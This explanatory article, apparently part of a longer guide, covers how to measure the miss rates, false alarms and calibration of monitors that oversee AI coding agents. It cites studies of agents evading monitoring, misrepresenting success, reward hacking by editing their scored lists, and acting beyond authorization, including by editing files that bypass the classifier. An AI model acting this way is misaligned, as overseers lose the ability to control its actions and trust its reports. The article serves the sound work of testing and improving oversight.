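Few operators know their base rate. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) studied 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in around 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success in a similar share. A session contains many actions, so the rate per action is lower. If each session had 50 actions and each bad session had one harmful action, a rate of 2% per session would be 1 in 2,500 actions, and auto mode's precision would be about 8%. This estimate is rough because Zhang counted some behavior that auto mode doesn't try to block, such as claiming that an unfinished task is finished.

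Counting blocks doesn't show whether a monitor is useful. Anthropic reports that about 10% of coding sessions at the payroll company Gusto include a block, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is "doing real work" without slowing legitimate tasks. But with a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 checked actions, all harmless, has about a 10% chance of at least one block if the errors are independent. Gusto would have to read a sample of its blocks to estimate how many were right.

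A high detection rate doesn't guarantee high precision. OpenTools' news report *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* describes a study of AI models that read agents' logs. The models caught about 98% of reward hacking, in which an agent raises its score without doing the task the score is meant to measure. But the report gives a ratio of 3,000 false alarms to 2,000 real catches, a precision of 40%.

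The study is probably Hall and Thompson's *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (2026), which discusses an investigation of a hack by a swarm of AI agents. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, ran the investigation and spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyze the evidence, which included about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. With that much material, people can read little beyond what the AI flags, so the number of false alarms largely determines their workload.

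### How the same monitor does on harder cases

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode on 128 requests that had a clear goal but left the scope or the risk unclear. The tasks were cleaning up branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and deleting old build files. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a summary of the study, gives the counts:

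| | Blocked | Allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond what the user had authorized | 27 | 115 |
| Authorized | 22 | 89 |

The miss rate was 81.0%, with a 95% interval of 73.8% to 87.4%, and the false-alarm rate was 19.8%. Both are far worse than Anthropic's figures. Ji and colleagues attribute the gap in miss rates to the different workload, and don't see their result as contradicting Anthropic's. They wrote the requests so that the agent would often have to choose between a permitted target and a forbidden one close to it, but most real commands don't involve that choice. They published the study in April, before the improvements that Anthropic announced in August.

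Auto mode allows edits to files inside the project without sending them to the classifier, and 93 of the 253 actions were such edits. When the usual command-line tool was missing, the agent often got the same effect by editing a file. On the 160 actions that the classifier did check, the miss rate was 70.3% and the false-alarm rate was 31.9%. These figures imply that 51 of the 115 misses were edits that the classifier never received. Those edits, 36% of the unauthorized actions, would have gone through even with a perfect classifier, and an operator who tested only the classifier would not discover them.

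Auto mode also did better on bulk operations than on small ones. According to Machine Heart, it missed 94.4% of unauthorized actions on single-object requests and 77.6% on requests covering the most objects. Deleting a colleague's branch is closer to the single-object case.

Precision in this test was 55%, much higher than the 17% estimated from Anthropic's rates, even though this monitor did far worse. Precision was higher because 56% of the actions in the test were unauthorized. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, the same miss and false-alarm rates would give a precision of about 0.1%. Operators should calculate precision from the two error rates and the base rate of the real traffic, and never take it from a test set with an artificial mix of cases.

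The error rates also depend on how evaluators produce the harmful cases. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (Griffin, Makins et al., 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, found that one monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.5% to 23.0% when only the method of generating attacks changed.

### Choosing acceptable cases that resemble harmful ones

A test can make a monitor look better than it is if the acceptable cases are easy to tell from the harmful ones. If all the harmful cases mention passwords and none of the acceptable ones do, a monitor can score perfectly by flagging the word "password".

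One remedy is to pair the cases, as Yang and colleagues did in a test of 3,010 samples where each request appears once with a harmful response and once with an acceptable one. The harmful responses range from insecure code to subtler faults, such as letting a hint in the question steer the answer. Across 22 language models used as monitors, miss rates ranged from below 10% to about 70%, and most models with fewer misses had more false alarms.

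Yang and colleagues also trained a small model on 153,581 examples to see whether training on easily collected misbehavior would help it detect subtler kinds. The gains were mostly limited to misbehavior similar to the training examples. Testing a monitor on data that resembles its training data will therefore probably underestimate how often it misses misbehavior.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shall We Approve?*, built 102 dangerous tasks, each with a safe twin that has the same request and the same command but a harmless tool behind it. The command "make clean", for example, runs whatever instructions a project's build file contains. In one project it deletes temporary files, and in another it deletes the source code. A monitor that reads only the request and the command cannot tell the twins apart.

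In tests of six existing systems, including auto mode with an OpenAI model as its classifier, the share of dangerous tasks that ended in harm ranged from 35.3% to 94.1%. On a different set of 682 tasks, where the danger was less hidden, the share was 14.8% to 21.2%. These figures also depend on what the agent tries to do and how it responds to a block, so they are not miss rates.

Wu and colleagues' own system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated container and gives a language model a summary of the effects. If the model blocks the command, Caper restores the container to its earlier state. With Caper, 7.8% of the tasks with hidden dangers ended in harm, and it blocked only 1.0% of the matching safe tasks. Like the test of outdated citations, this result is evidence that many errors come from missing information. Running a command in a copy of the repository also helps an operator label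 test cases, because it shows what the command would delete.

Honest mistakes are another kind of acceptable case that is hard to classify. In *Hacking or Just Failing?*, Kezendirane (2026) had an AI agent match orders with delivery records. The agent could see its score, which was the share of orders on its list that it had marked complete. It could cheat by removing unfinished orders from the list or by marking orders complete without doing the work. Cheating could leave a gap between the agent's score and its real progress, but so could doing the work badly.

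To label an episode, Kezendirane replayed the agent's actions and checked whether it had used either method of cheating. He then reversed the suspected cheating and checked whether the score fell. The 60 episodes included 14 with attempted cheating and 35 honest failures.

| Monitor | Cheating caught, out of 14 | Honest failures flagged, out of 35 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, told to judge by the effect on the score | 4 | 0 |
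| Llama 3.1 8B, told to look for two specific actions | 13 | 20 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, told to judge by the effect on the score | 9 | 1 |
| Two fixed rules, no language model | 14 | 1 |

Changing the prompt made Llama catch more cheating but also produce many more false alarms. Gemini separated the two kinds of episode better, although 14 cases are too few for a precise estimate. The fixed rules did best, as expected, because they check for the same two actions that Kezendirane used to define cheating.

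He then tried a method of cheating that neither the rules nor the prompts mentioned. In these scripted episodes, the agent added extra orders to its list and completed them, which raised the share of completed orders. Gemini flagged none of the 30 episodes, even though it usually described the agent's actions correctly. In a second round, Llama flagged all 25 cheating episodes and none of 25 similar honest ones, but it justified its correct flags with things the agent had never done, as in version A of the branch example. An operator who tested only for known methods of cheating would have chosen the rules and learned nothing about how the monitors handle new methods.

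### Sampling what the monitor passed

The only direct way to measure how much harm gets past a monitor in practice is to read some of the traffic it passed. Test cases can't show this, because nobody knows in advance what the monitor is missing.

This matters especially for monitors with several layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's internal traffic with four automated layers, followed by a human response:

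- Layer 0: activation probes
- Layer 1: a language model that reviews activity
- Layer 2: an AI agent that investigates
- Layer 3: an automated investigation

OpenAI evaluates the system with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat it. The company also audits its current internal traffic.

If each layer examines only what the previous one flagged, misses accumulate. Three layers that each catch 90% of what they should will together catch 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the harmful cases. An audit that starts from the first layer's flags will never find the cases that layer missed, so auditors have to sample from all the unflagged traffic, including actions that no layer checked, such as the file edits in Ji and colleagues' test.

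Suppose an operator reads a random 5% of the unflagged activity and finds 3 harmful cases. The best estimate of the total number of missed cases is 3 ÷ 0.05, or 60. This estimate is uncertain because a different random 5% could have contained 1 case or 7. For rare events, the count in a random sample roughly follows a Poisson distribution, so a count of 3 gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 8.77 for the average count. Dividing these limits by 0.05 gives an interval of about 12 to 175 missed cases.

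The operator can estimate the miss rate by dividing the estimated number of missed harmful cases by the total of missed and correctly flagged ones. If the monitor missed an estimated 60 and correctly flagged 240 in the same period, the estimated miss rate is 60 ÷ 300, or 20%, with a range of about 5% to 42%. Finding no harmful cases in the sample would show only, with 95% confidence, that the monitor had missed fewer than about 60.

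Such samples take a lot of work to review. In the example with one million actions, auto mode passes about 995,000, of which 170 are harmful. A 5% sample would contain about 50,000 actions, and someone who read them all would expect to find only 8 or 9 misses.

An operator can find more misses for the same amount of review by sampling some groups of actions more heavily. At auto mode's March rates, the first stage would pass about 914,000 actions, 66 of them harmful. The second stage would clear about 81,000 that the first had flagged, 104 of them harmful. A reviewer would find about one miss in every 780 actions cleared by the second stage, compared with one in every 14,000 passed by the first.

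Suppose the operator reads 10% of the cleared actions and finds 10 misses, and reads 1% of the others and finds 1. Dividing each count by the share sampled gives an estimate of 100 + 100 = 200 misses, from reading about 17,000 actions instead of 50,000. The second 100 is very uncertain because it comes from a single case, but the operator still can't skip that group, because it contains everything the first stage missed.

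With so few real misses, the readers' own mistakes matter too. If a reader wrongly labels 1 in 10,000 harmless actions as harmful, a sample of 50,000 will yield about 5 false misses alongside the 8 or 9 real ones. A second person should check every apparent miss before the operator counts it. Readers will also overlook some harmful actions, which makes the estimate too low. The operator can measure how often this happens by mixing known harmful cases into the sample and counting how many the readers find.

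## Checking that the monitor's confidence matches its accuracy

An operator can also use the labeled cases collected for measuring error rates to check whether the monitor's confidence scores are calibrated. This matters when the operator acts on the scores, for instance by automatically blocking a command scored at 95% but sending one scored at 60% to a reviewer.

Some monitors score how likely their verdict is to be right, and others score how likely the case is to be harmful. The two numbers are the same when the monitor flags a case, but they add up to 100% when it passes one, so 90% confidence in a pass means a 10% chance of harm. An operator has to know which number the monitor gives before testing the monitor.

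### Measuring calibration

The usual test sorts verdicts into groups by confidence and compares each group's average confidence with the share of its verdicts that were right. Suppose a monitor gives 1,000 verdicts:

| Confidence | Verdicts | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 500 | 80% | 15 points |
| 75% | 300 | 70% | 5 points |
| 55% | 200 | 55% | 0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap, weighted by the size of each group:

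ECE = Σ (verdicts in group ÷ all verdicts) × |share right − average confidence|

The weighted average gap between the monitor's confidence and its accuracy is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.09, so the monitor is overconfident by 9 percentage points on average. The gap is largest at 95% confidence, where an operator is most likely to act without checking.

Part of the gap between confidence and accuracy can be due to chance. With 500 verdicts, the 95% interval for the top group's accuracy is about 76% to 83%, so its overconfidence is real. The middle group's interval is about 65% to 75%, so its gap may be mostly chance. In a group of 20 verdicts given at 80% confidence, even a perfectly calibrated monitor's accuracy would differ from its confidence by 7 points on average. Small tests therefore make the ECE look too high.

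The Brier score needs no groups. It is the average squared difference between the confidence p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1 ÷ N) × Σ (p − y)²

A lower Brier score is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25. A monitor gets its best expected score by giving the true probability, so exaggerating can't improve it. The monitor in the example scores 0.205, slightly worse than the 0.202 it would have scored by giving its overall accuracy of 72% for every verdict. Its confidence levels do carry information, because replacing them with the true rates of 80%, 70% and 55% would lower the score to 0.193, but its overconfidence raises the score by more than that information lowers it.

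An average over all verdicts can hide serious miscalibration in the flags. In the earlier example of a million actions, the monitor raised 4,826 flags, of which 830 were correct. Suppose it gave every flag 95% confidence and its passes were perfectly calibrated. Its flags would be right only 17% of the time, yet its ECE over all verdicts would be 0.004, because flags are less than 0.5% of them. An operator should calculate the ECE for flags and passes separately.

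*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) found a similar problem when it tested content moderators on about 1,400 items, half of them harmful. Llama 3.1 8B had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.030 on the harmful items and 0.730 on the benign ones, most of which it confidently flagged. OLMo 2 7B had the lowest overall ECE of the five main models but missed 54% of the harmful items.

Another useful measure is the share of all verdicts that are wrong despite a confidence above 90%, which is 10% in the example above. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports this measure for several guard models. Two of the most accurate guards, Qwen3Guard and WildGuard, had less reliable confidence scores than a guard built on a different kind of model.

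### Calibrated scores can still be useless

Suppose 10 of 1,000 cases are harmful, and monitor A assigns every case a 1% chance of harm. It is perfectly calibrated, but a reviewer learns nothing about which cases to read. Monitor B assigns a 40% chance of harm to 20 cases, of which 8 are harmful, and a 0.2% chance to the other 980, of which 2 are harmful. It is calibrated too, and a reviewer who reads its top 20 cases will find 8 harmful ones, while 20 cases picked at random would usually contain none.

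Monitor B does have the better Brier score, 0.0068 to 0.0099. But both scores look excellent simply because harm is rare. An operator should compare a monitor's Brier score with the score it would get by predicting the base rate of harm for every case.

A monitor can also rank cases perfectly but give scores that are useless as probabilities. For example, a monitor that gives every harmful case a score of 3% and every harmless case 2% has an AUROC of 1.

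A high AUROC doesn't guarantee useful alarms, because it averages performance over thresholds, including many that no operator would choose. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested probes that predict whether an agent will carry out an instruction planted in material it has read. One probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed the planted instruction at least once.

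### Choosing a threshold from costs

When scores are calibrated probabilities of harm, an operator can work out the flagging threshold from the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability that a case is harmful, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_miss the cost of a miss. Flagging is a mistake only if the case is harmless, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FA. The expected cost of passing the case is p × C_miss. Flagging is cheaper when

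(1 − p) × C_FA < p × C_miss

which rearranges to

p > C_FA ÷ (C_FA + C_miss)

In the branch example, suppose a false alarm delays the user by 10 minutes, and deleting the colleague's branch destroys 500 minutes of work. A miss is then 50 times as bad as a false alarm, and the monitor should block a command when the chance of harm exceeds 10 ÷ (10 + 500), or about 2%. It should therefore block even a command that is 97% likely to be harmless, so low precision can be sensible. But if a flag led to suspension, and a wrongful suspension were four times as bad as a miss, the threshold would be 80%.

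The formula holds only if a correct flag takes no time and prevents all of the harm. If a reviewer also spends 5 minutes on every flag, the threshold becomes (10 + 5) ÷ 510, or about 3%.

Operators usually have to guess how much harm a monitor's mistakes do, but sometimes they can measure it. *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor* (2026) considers a monitor that flags doubtful steps in a model's reasoning so that the model reconsiders them. With Llama 3.1 8B, false alarms derailed correct solutions 13.0% or 22.8% of the time, depending on how the flag prompted the model to respond. At least 56.0% or 58.9% of the flags, respectively, had to be right for the monitor to do more good than harm. In the best case, another model could benefit from a monitor whose flags were wrong more than 70% of the time.

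A threshold of 2% works only if the scores are accurate near 2%. An expected calibration error (ECE) based on ten equal-width groups won't show whether they are, because it puts every score from 0 to 10% in the same group. The operator should use narrower groups around the threshold.

### When the base rate changes

Developers often train and test monitors on data that is half harmful and half harmless. Scores calibrated on such data will be far too high on ordinary traffic.

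The correction is easiest to calculate using odds. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless cases, a score of 90% means that harmful cases outnumber harmless ones 9 to 1 among cases with that score. Because the two groups are the same size, that score is nine times as common among harmful cases as among harmless ones. If only 1 case in 100 is harmful, the odds of harm before seeing the score are 1 to 99. Multiplying these odds by 9 gives 9 to 99, a probability of 9 ÷ 108, or about 8%.

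The same calculation gives the uncorrected score at which to flag when a miss costs 50 times as much as a false alarm:

| Base rate | What a score of 90% means | Uncorrected score at which to flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 90% | 2% |
| 1 in 100 | 8% | 66% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.9% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.09% | 99.5% |

An operator who skipped the correction and flagged everything above 2% would probably stop a large share of harmless work.

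In general, the correction adds the same amount to every score's log-odds, log(p ÷ (1 − p)). *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026), a study of medical triage, sets this amount so that the average corrected score equals the share of positive cases in a labeled sample of the new cases. When harm is rare, the sample has to be large, since 500 cases may include no harmful ones.

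The correction assumes that only the mix of harmful and harmless cases has changed. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) states that the distribution of scores within each group must stay the same. If the new traffic also contains unfamiliar kinds of harmless work, the corrected scores can still be wrong.

Few monitors may be good enough for realistic base rates. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models predict unethical behavior, assumes a base rate of 8%. It counts a monitor as informative if it misses at most 25% of the unethical cases and at least 70% of its flags are right. None of the models met both conditions. A monitor that missed 25% of the unethical cases would need a false-alarm rate of at most 2.8% for 70% of its flags to be right. At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, it would need a false-alarm rate of at most 0.03%.

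### Where confidence scores come from

A monitor built on a language model can produce a confidence score in several ways:

- **Stated number.** The model writes its confidence as part of its answer.
- **Token probabilities.** The operator reads the probability the model gives to the word "unsafe" and compares it with the probability of "safe".
- **Agreement across runs.** The operator runs the model, say, ten times on the same case and counts how often it gives the most common verdict.
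- **Probe.** The operator trains a probe to estimate whether the verdict is right.

The first three were all badly overconfident in tests by Tian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*. They asked 14 models which of two answers was correct, on 350 pairs in which the wrong answer contained a subtle error. OpenAI's GPT-4o was right 50% of the time, no better than chance. Its ECE was 0.39 with stated numbers, 0.45 with token probabilities and 0.47 with agreement across ten runs. Agreement can't reveal a mistake that the model makes on every run. DeepSeek-R1 was right 77% of the time, with an ECE of 0.12 for its stated numbers.

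Some newer models do better. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, including some that nobody could answer without having been at a particular place. On the Brier score, where lower is better, random answers given with 25% confidence would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer with internet access, while five of the 15 models did worse than random answers. Claude Opus 4.6 was somewhat underconfident on every type of question, so an operator shouldn't assume that all models err in the same direction. The benchmark used general questions rather than monitoring cases.

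Probes are the most promising source for operators who have access to the model's activations. Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, trained probes to minimize the Brier score on two kinds of judgment, which answer is correct and which one people prefer. They then tested the probes on two unfamiliar benchmarks. The ECEs for Llama 70B as the judge were:

| Source of confidence | Correctness, familiar data | JudgeBench (new, hard) | RewardBench (new, easier) |
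|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.131 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Agreement across ten runs | 0.208 | 0.243 | 0.052 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe needed about a tenth as much computing power as repeated runs. It did worse on RewardBench because it was too cautious there. The judges were usually right on that benchmark, so habitually high confidence happened to match their accuracy. A test on easy cases can therefore make an overconfident monitor look well calibrated.

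Findings differ on whether stated numbers or token probabilities are better. Hu found that stated numbers had the lower calibration error in all six general-purpose models tested. *Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2026) found token probabilities far more useful when false alarms had to be rare. With thresholds set so that the model QwQ-32B would flag at most 1% of safe texts, it caught 30.6% of unsafe texts using token probabilities and 10.0% using stated numbers. On several datasets, it caught none using stated numbers.

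Both findings can be true because the numbers a model states are coarse. If a model writes "95" for 5% of harmless cases and never goes higher, a threshold at 95 gives too many false alarms and a threshold above it catches nothing. The scale of 1 to 10 that Hu used can't express a 2% chance of harm. Token probabilities can take any value, so an operator can set a precise threshold and then correct the probabilities.

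### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling is a simple correction that divides every score's log-odds by a number T, which the operator fits on labeled cases. A T above 1 pulls scores toward 50%. In the example with 1,000 verdicts, a T of 2 would turn 95%, 75% and 55% into 81%, 63% and 53%, and the ECE would fall from 0.09 to about 0.03. The verdicts and their ranking would stay the same. Hu found that fitting one T per model cut calibration error by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

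A correction that works on one kind of case may fail on another. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had models estimate the probability that an answer was correct in eight domains, such as mathematics, code and summaries. They then fitted corrections in one domain and applied them in another, making 448 such transfers in their main test. Temperature scaling, which only stretches or shrinks the log-odds, made the Brier score worse in 13% of transfers. Platt scaling, which also shifts them, made it worse in 34%. Temperature scaling probably did better because it fits only one number. When they instead fitted the temperature on 16 labeled cases from the new domain, the score got worse in only 9%.

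They also tried a base-rate correction that needs no new labels. It helped in simulations where only the base rate changed. But it made the scores worse in 49% of the real transfers, evidently because the domains differed in more than their base rates.

Afrin and Shihab prove that no method can guarantee good calibration in a new domain without labels or further assumptions. In their example, every verdict in the new domain gets the same score, and the true accuracy could be either 25% or 75%. The operator sees identical scores either way, so any number he assigns will be off by at least 25 points in one of the two cases. For a monitor that moves from coding agents to customer-service chats, even a few dozen labeled chats would probably help more than a sophisticated correction fitted on coding-agent data. If harm is rare in the chats, some of the labeled ones have to be chats the monitor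 scored highly, with an adjustment for the uneven sampling.

Better confidence scores don't always lead to better decisions. In one test, Afrin and Shihab accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 50% and applied a fixed penalty for each one they set aside. Platt scaling fitted on the other domains pushed many scores below 50%, so the share of accepted verdicts fell from 74% to 37% and the average penalty rose from 0.507 to 0.728. An operator should measure false alarms and misses again after any recalibration.

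### Reasoning before the verdict

Letting a monitor reason in writing before its verdict often raises its average accuracy, but it can make the monitor worse when false alarms have to be rare. Chegini and colleagues compared the two ways of using a Llama 8B model trained to classify unsafe text:

| | Accuracy at the default threshold | Unsafe texts caught at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| With reasoning | 80.6% | 13.8% |
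| Without reasoning | 76.9% | 40.0% |

To find out why, they stopped the reasoning after each token and read the model's probability that the text was unsafe. One harmless request asked for a script for a short video about making money with AI tools. The probability began at 9% and rose to 99% as the model wrote about scams and vulnerable people. The probability also rose on average across the false alarms in several datasets.

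When a monitor assigns near-certain confidence to its mistakes, no strict threshold works well. A threshold high enough to exclude the confident false alarms also discards most of the correct flags.

Averaging the scores from the modes with and without reasoning helped. When QwQ-32B checked whether answers were supported by their sources, at a 1% false alarm rate it caught 51.8% of unsupported answers without reasoning, 39.2% with reasoning and 58.0% with the average. Reasoning was better on two of the six datasets, most clearly on CovidQA, where it caught 70.6%, compared with 26.6% without reasoning. On that dataset the reasoning model raised few false alarms even at its default threshold.

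The GPT-5 results in *ConfidenceBench* seem to contradict this. The model's Brier score improved from 0.141 with low reasoning effort to 0.117 with standard effort and 0.121 with high effort. But the Brier score covers all cases, while a 1% limit depends on the few harmless cases with the highest scores. GPT-5 also stated its confidence as a number, and Chegini and colleagues found that reasoning helped with stated numbers too, raising the share of unsafe texts caught from 10.0% to 15.5%.

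Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code is a partial counterexample, since its second stage reasons and cuts the false alarm rate from 8.5% to 0.4%. But the monitor blocks a command only if both stages flag it, so it gets some of the benefit of combining two verdicts. To tell whether it is a full counterexample, we would need to know how the quick stage performs alone with a stricter threshold, which Anthropic hasn't published.

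### Thresholds with a statistical guarantee

An operator who can't quantify the harm from each kind of error can instead set a limit on one of them, such as a false-alarm rate of 1%. Choosing the threshold that gave 1% on a test set is risky, because the rate may be higher on new data. Conformal risk control adds a margin to account for this. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitors that score a response while a model is writing it.

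The operator collects n harmless cases and, for each possible threshold, counts the number k that the monitor would flag. He then chooses the threshold that flags the most cases while still satisfying

(k + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 499 harmless cases and a limit of 1%, k can be at most 4. With fewer than 99 cases, no threshold qualifies, even one that flags none of them.

The same formula can limit misses if the operator uses harmful cases instead. With Anthropic's 52 harmful actions, the operator could set a limit of 10% by allowing at most 4 misses among them, but could not set any limit below 1.9%. A stricter limit on misses means more false alarms.

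This guarantee holds on average across the samples the operator might have drawn. With 19 harmless cases and a limit of 5%, the formula allows a threshold equal to the highest score among them, but there is a 38% chance (0.95 to the power of 19) that the true false-alarm rate is above 5%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, in which the operator can be, for example, 95% confident that the rate is within the limit. Gao calculates that this requires at least 59 harmless cases for a limit of 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299. The cases must be independent, so ten attempts at the same task count as one.

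For an agent, the limit on false alarms should usually apply to whole tasks. A 5% chance of a false alarm at each step becomes a 40% chance of at least one over ten steps if the errors are independent. Schirmer and colleagues avoid this by counting a response as flagged if its score crosses the threshold at any point.

A limit on false alarms doesn't ensure that the monitor catches much. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary of the CRC Monitor study, gives results for a limit of 20%. The system caught about 99.5% of harmful outputs on one dataset, where its scores came from a model trained on similar data. It caught only 32% of harmful conversations on another, where the scores came from a general safety classifier.

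The guarantee also assumes that future cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. Gao set thresholds for a 10% false-alarm rate on one set of agent tasks, but on new tasks two monitors had rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. For the first monitor, the probability of so many false alarms by chance was about 0.2%. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) moved thresholds between datasets for tasks such as extracting names from text and answering questions. The error rate exceeded the target in 14 of 16 transfers.

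Attackers can undermine a guarantee about misses by looking for harmful actions that get low scores. This could matter a lot, since miss rates in the UK AI Security Institute's study varied greatly with the attack method. A guarantee about false alarms is safer from attackers because it depends only on harmless work, but it still covers only the average user. In one of Gao's tests, the false-alarm rate was 2.7% overall and 14.3% on tasks involving the messaging program Slack, although this came from only two false alarms.

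Some systems use a guaranteed limit on their error rate to decide when to withhold a verdict. The AI judge in *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) searches the web when its confidence is low, and passes the case to a person if its confidence stays low. The limit applies only to the verdicts the judge gives.

If a monitor's overall error rate is above the target, it has to withhold at least (error rate − target) ÷ (1 − target) of its verdicts, according to Kotte. The monitor with 1,000 verdicts was wrong 28% of the time, so for a target of 10% it would have to pass at least 20% of cases to people. That minimum is enough only if the monitor's confidence scores pick out the errors perfectly. Even among this monitor's most confident verdicts, 20% were wrong, so no threshold on its scores could reach the target. The operator would need a better monitor or a better source of scores.

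### A score for the verdict is not a score for the explanation

All these methods calibrate only the monitor's confidence in its verdict. In version A of the branch example, the monitor could have a well-calibrated 95% confidence in its block and still have invented the production database. If 30% of correct verdicts have a wrong explanation, as Lu and colleagues found for software flaws, and explanations are no better when confidence is high, only about two-thirds of flags scored 95% will be both correct and correctly explained. To estimate the probability that an explanation is correct, an operator also has to label explanations and calibrate a separate score against those labels.

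An explanation can sound more or less certain than the monitor's score. In the video script example, the model's reasoning ended cautiously, saying "it is possible that some users may be exposed" to unsafe or misleading content, but the model put the probability that the request was unsafe at 99%. Another monitor might write that a command "will clearly destroy a teammate's work" when its score is 55%. An operator can test whether such wording tracks accuracy the same way they test scores, by grouping verdicts by how assertive their explanations are and checking how often each group is right.

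## Checking an explanation against the record

An operator can test whether an explanation is grounded by comparing its claims with the record of the case. Judging the explanation as a whole is unreliable, because a reader can easily overlook one false claim among several true ones. It is better to check each claim separately:

1. Split the explanation into claims, each of which could be true or false by itself.
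2. Require the monitor to cite a line, command or quotation from the record for every claim.
3. Have a program check that each cited item exists and that each quotation matches the record.
4. Check that the cited item supports the claim. This usually takes a person or a language model.
5. Check that the supported claims are enough, under the policy, to justify the verdict.

Suppose that in version A of the branch example, the monitor writes that the agent issued a deletion command, that the command targeted the production database, and that the user had not asked for this.

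| Claim | Cited item | Does the item exist? | Does it support the claim? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent issued a deletion command | The command | Yes | Yes |
| The target was the production database | The command | Yes | No, it names branches |
| The user had not asked to delete a database | The user's request | Yes | Yes |

The program's check passes because the command and the request both exist. The fourth step shows that the command contains no reference to a database. Without the database claim, the explanation has only a deletion command and a user's request for a deletion. Those don't justify a block, so the explanation fails. The block is still right, but for a reason the monitor never gave. If the monitor had quoted a database command that appears nowhere in the record, the program alone would have caught it.

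Some tools already support part of this procedure. NIST, the US standards agency, describes Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reviewing AI transcripts that the UK AI Security Institute built with Meridian Labs. In an example from Meridian Labs' *LLM Scanner*, a model cites message M2 when explaining that an assistant refused a request. Inspect Scout turns the label "M2" into a reference to that message, so a reviewer can go straight to the evidence.

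### Where claim-by-claim checks go wrong

A citation can be real and still not support the claim. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) makes this point about court filings, where invented cases get most of the attention but a lawyer can also cite a real case for something it doesn't establish.

Counting citations is an even weaker test. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026) evaluated language models' explanations of software bugs, and counted an explanation as grounded if it referred to the code at least twice. The paper calls this a lightweight proxy. The report that blamed sprintf for a flaw in the use of strncpy would probably pass. In the same study, which covered only 12 bugs, models given the lowest-rated explanations sometimes produced fewer working repairs than models given none.

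A checker needs three possible answers for each claim, because the record may support it, contradict it or not settle it. *When Citations Mislead?* (2026) tests models with 3,396 claims about court decisions, each labeled with one of these three answers. Some claims add a plausible detail that the decision doesn't contain, such as the trial judge's name. A checker limited to "true" or "false" would have to guess about these.

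Sometimes the record is incomplete. *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), a study of monitors for AI agents, left out 17 of 1,809 cases because the record didn't show enough of what had happened to the files. In the branch example, the operator would have to save the list of branches and their merge status when the monitor makes its decision. A week later the repository may have changed, and without that information nobody could tell whether the command had threatened a colleague's work.

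The checker can also introduce errors. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026) examined 25 statements about Canadian case law that an AI judge had called ungrounded. The largest group, 38%, were remarks that introduced or summed up the documents. In one case, the software rewrote a claim to stand alone and named the employer instead of the government, so the judge checked a claim that was not in the answer. Some other statements were true but cited the wrong document. An operator should keep the original sentence next to each rewritten claim, and search the rest of the record before calling a claim false.

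Operators also have to decide what happens when an explanation fails the check. In the monitor that *Blocking at the Boundary* describes, a language model proposes evidence with citations, and code decides whether to block using only verified citations, so an invented claim can't cause a block. But in version A, where the database is the only reason given, this rule would let the command through and the colleague would lose the branch. If a miss could do serious harm, the system should hold the command for a reviewer instead.

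### VERA: explanations that a program can check

Most of the work in claim-by-claim checking is in the fourth step, where a language model or a person has to interpret prose. In *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning*, a team at Carnegie Mellon University describes VERA, a system that makes the model fill in a structured record so that a program can do much of this work.

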